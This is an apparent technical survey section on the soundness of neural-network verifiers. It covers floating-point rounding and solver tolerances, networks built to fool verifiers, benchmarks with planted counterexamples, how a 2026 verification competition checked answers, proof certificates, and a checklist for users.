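Rounding in the verifier can make a bound slightly too tight. The standard remedy is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The bounds are then valid for the network in exact arithmetic. To make them valid for the network as it actually runs, the verifier must also widen each layer's range by that layer's largest possible rounding error. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU.

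MILP solvers also have tolerances. By default, Gurobi accepts solutions that violate a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶, and accepts a binary variable within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number. If δ = 0.00001, the constraint a ≤ uδ lets a neuron that is supposedly off output up to 0.1 when u = 10,000, but only 0.00001 when u = 1. Very loose bounds can therefore lead to false counterexamples, which the user can catch by running the network on them.

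False proofs arise when the solver's arithmetic gives a small positive minimum margin but the true minimum is slightly negative. A user can guard against this by requiring a margin well above the tolerances, such as 10⁻⁴. This precaution is sensible but doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, because errors can grow as they pass through the network.

### Networks designed to fool a verifier

By 2021, researchers had shown that attackers could exploit these errors. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard gave efficient methods for finding inputs that contradict a verifier's verdict, and used them against two verifiers. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues considered an attacker who designs the network. They argued that this attacker can make the gap between what the verifier models and what the network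 computes arbitrarily large. Their main target was MIPVerify.

The sum 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 shows how such a gap arises. In exact arithmetic it equals 1, but 32-bit floating-point numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing and the computed result is 0. Subtracting before adding 1 gives the correct answer. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which the hardware adds its terms, and the network file does not usually specify that order.

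Murray tested a similar attack on a formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which calculates in exact fractions. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the margin can change as the input changes. If the margin at an image exceeds this constant times ε, the certifier concludes that no image within distance ε has a different label. (Here ε limits the Euclidean distance between images, rather than the change per pixel.) The constant is usually an overestimate, which could leave enough slack to absorb any rounding.

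On three ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below the 0.141 to 0.3 used in practice. Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding 1,000,000 to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the change makes almost no difference, but in 32-bit arithmetic it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but a search found genuine counterexamples for 24 of them. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 2.5 and 7.9 percent of the certified images. The search may have missed others.

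Anyone who accepts networks from an untrusted supplier therefore needs a verifier that accounts for rounding. Murray's certifier bounds how far rounding can move the outputs for any input within ε. It rejected every certificate that the search had refuted, and it lost little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10. Bound propagation can lose more certified accuracy. GPUPoly also accounts for rounding, but in 32-bit arithmetic it certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks Murray tried. These were dense networks, so the loss may differ on other architectures.

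### Verifying the code that runs

A more direct approach is to verify the program that implements the network, with its actual number format and order of operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C programs with known answers. The programs ranged from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

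One of the functions was SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows, but the 32-bit version does, returning 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003. A verifier that uses real arithmetic would prove that the function never decreases, whereas a software verifier should find the violation.

On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11 percent of the programs and incorrect ones on 3 percent. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh, but the results hardly improved. For now, these tools are more useful for checking an activation function or a single layer than for replacing a network verifier.

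### Benchmarks with known answers

Implementation bugs can cause much larger errors than rounding. These bugs are hard to notice on ordinary benchmarks, because when one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether the proof is right. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for an entire benchmark of vision transformers. Those proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

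Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, addressed this by training networks with counterexamples planted in advance. One part of the training loss makes the network misclassify each planted input by a small margin, and the other trains it to resist attacks everywhere else, so that a verifier can't find the planted input with a quick search and has to attempt a proof. They kept only the counterexamples that survived much stronger attacks, including projected gradient descent from 1,000 starting points with 5,000 steps each. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks.

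The benchmark exposed false proofs by three verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both gave false proofs on networks with average pooling, which replaces each patch of an image with its mean. Both compute their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which had a bug that produced invalid bounds without warning when the distance between neighbouring patches differed from the patch width. The developers have fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weaker evidence if they use the same library. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs on tanh networks and vision transformers. Its developers suspected its interaction with Gurobi, but Zhou and colleagues report no confirmed cause.

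In the 2025 competition, every SoundnessBench instance had a counterexample, so Kaulen and colleagues could treat any reported proof as a likely sign of a bug. The 2026 version also contains properties that hold, and five tools each proved 14 of its 60 instances.

The correct answers are known for SAT ReLU, another competition benchmark. Edoardo Manino generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas and encoded each as a ReLU network with one hidden layer, much as in the NP-hardness proof. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. As in the proof, every counterexample must make one output exactly zero, so a rounding error of 10⁻⁷ could hide a real one. The benchmark therefore tests how verifiers handle rounding as well as logic.

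### How the 2026 competition checked answers

If tools disagreed on an instance, the organisers placed the burden of proof on the tool that reported a violation. They ignored the output values in its counterexample file, ran the network on the submitted input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, and checked the result.

Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance on the constraints, so if a rule held on the box but failed just outside it, one tool could correctly prove the rule while another had a counterexample from outside the box accepted. In 2026 the input had to satisfy its limits exactly. A counterexample was correct if its outputs also met the violation conditions exactly. If they missed by up to 0.0001, the organisers put it in a separate class, which earned full points but could not be used to penalise a tool that had reported a proof.

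With the 150-point penalty, guessing would raise the expected score only for a tool that was right more than 93.75 percent of the time. But the penalty for a false proof applied only if another tool found a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs on all 200 vision-transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed instances where attacks found counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's extra proofs may be correct, but the competition provided no way to check them.

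The table gives the organisers' count of "incorrect results (or missing CE)" in the regular track, where CE stands for counterexample.

| Tool | Count | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | dist_shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
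| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These counts can include false proofs as well as correctly reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample. The published totals don't separate the two kinds of error for any tool. Agate's developer, David Shriver, traced invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. The remaining five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had no recorded errors.

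### Proof certificates

A counterexample is easy to check, but a verifier that proves a property normally reports only a single word. A proof certificate is a record that lets a separate, simpler program check the proof without repeating the search.

For branch and bound, the certificate lists the splits and gives a set of multipliers for each discarded case. In the running example, the certificate for the rule that p never exceeds 0.25 splits on the first neuron. If the neuron is off, p = −x1 − x2, and adding the constraints x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ 0, each with multiplier 1, shows that p ≤ 0. If it is on, p = −2x1, and the constraint x1 ≥ 0 with multiplier 2 gives the same limit. The checker confirms that both halves of the split are present, then adds the constraints in each half using the given multipliers.

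The checker can recompute the bound with exact fractions instead of relying on the solver's arithmetic. It can use the solver's rounded multipliers because any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound. Exact fractions can be slow on large networks, and for one such calculation Murray instead used 64-bit numbers and tracked the error.

A certificate for the final search still leaves out much of a combined pipeline.

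| Part of the pipeline | What the checker needs | Covered by a certificate for the final search alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the network and the rule | An independent reader for both files | No |
| Pre-activation bounds and stable neurons | The slopes and multipliers behind each bound | No |
| Cutting planes | A derivation of each cut | No |
| Splits | Both halves of every split | Yes |
| Discarded cases | Multipliers that prove each one | Yes |
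| The network's own rounding | A limit on the rounding error | No |

If an invalid upper bound of 0.5 is already in the encoding, the checker will accept a false proof, because each step follows from the constraints it was given. Bounds from α-CROWN are fairly easy to include in the certificate. It stores the final slopes, and the checker repeats one backward substitution per bound without any optimisation. Cuts are harder to include because commercial MILP solvers do not normally output their derivations.

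As Zhou and colleagues note, each existing proof-producing verifier is tied to one underlying solver, so it can't check verdicts from most other tools. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal for the competition is to require certificates for "unsat" answers.

### A checklist for users

1. Run every counterexample through the deployed software, and check the original input limits without any tolerance.
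2. Run the network on random inputs and confirm that every neuron stays within its bounds. Then fix a few of those inputs in the MILP and check that it has a solution with the same outputs.
3. Round bounds outward, and treat a neuron as unstable if its bound is too close to zero to be sure of the sign.
4. If a solver stops early, use its dual bound, never the best value it has found.
5. Compare the proved margin with the solver's tolerances and the network's possible rounding error. If the margin is smaller, record the answer as "unknown".
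6. Test the same version and settings on SoundnessBench, SAT ReLU and small networks with the same types of layer as the real one.
7. Repeat important proofs with a verifier that uses a different bound library and, if possible, a different solver.
8. If there is a certificate, check it with a separate program and list the parts of the pipeline it leaves out.
9. Save the network file, the rule, the software versions, the number format and the hardware details with the verdict.
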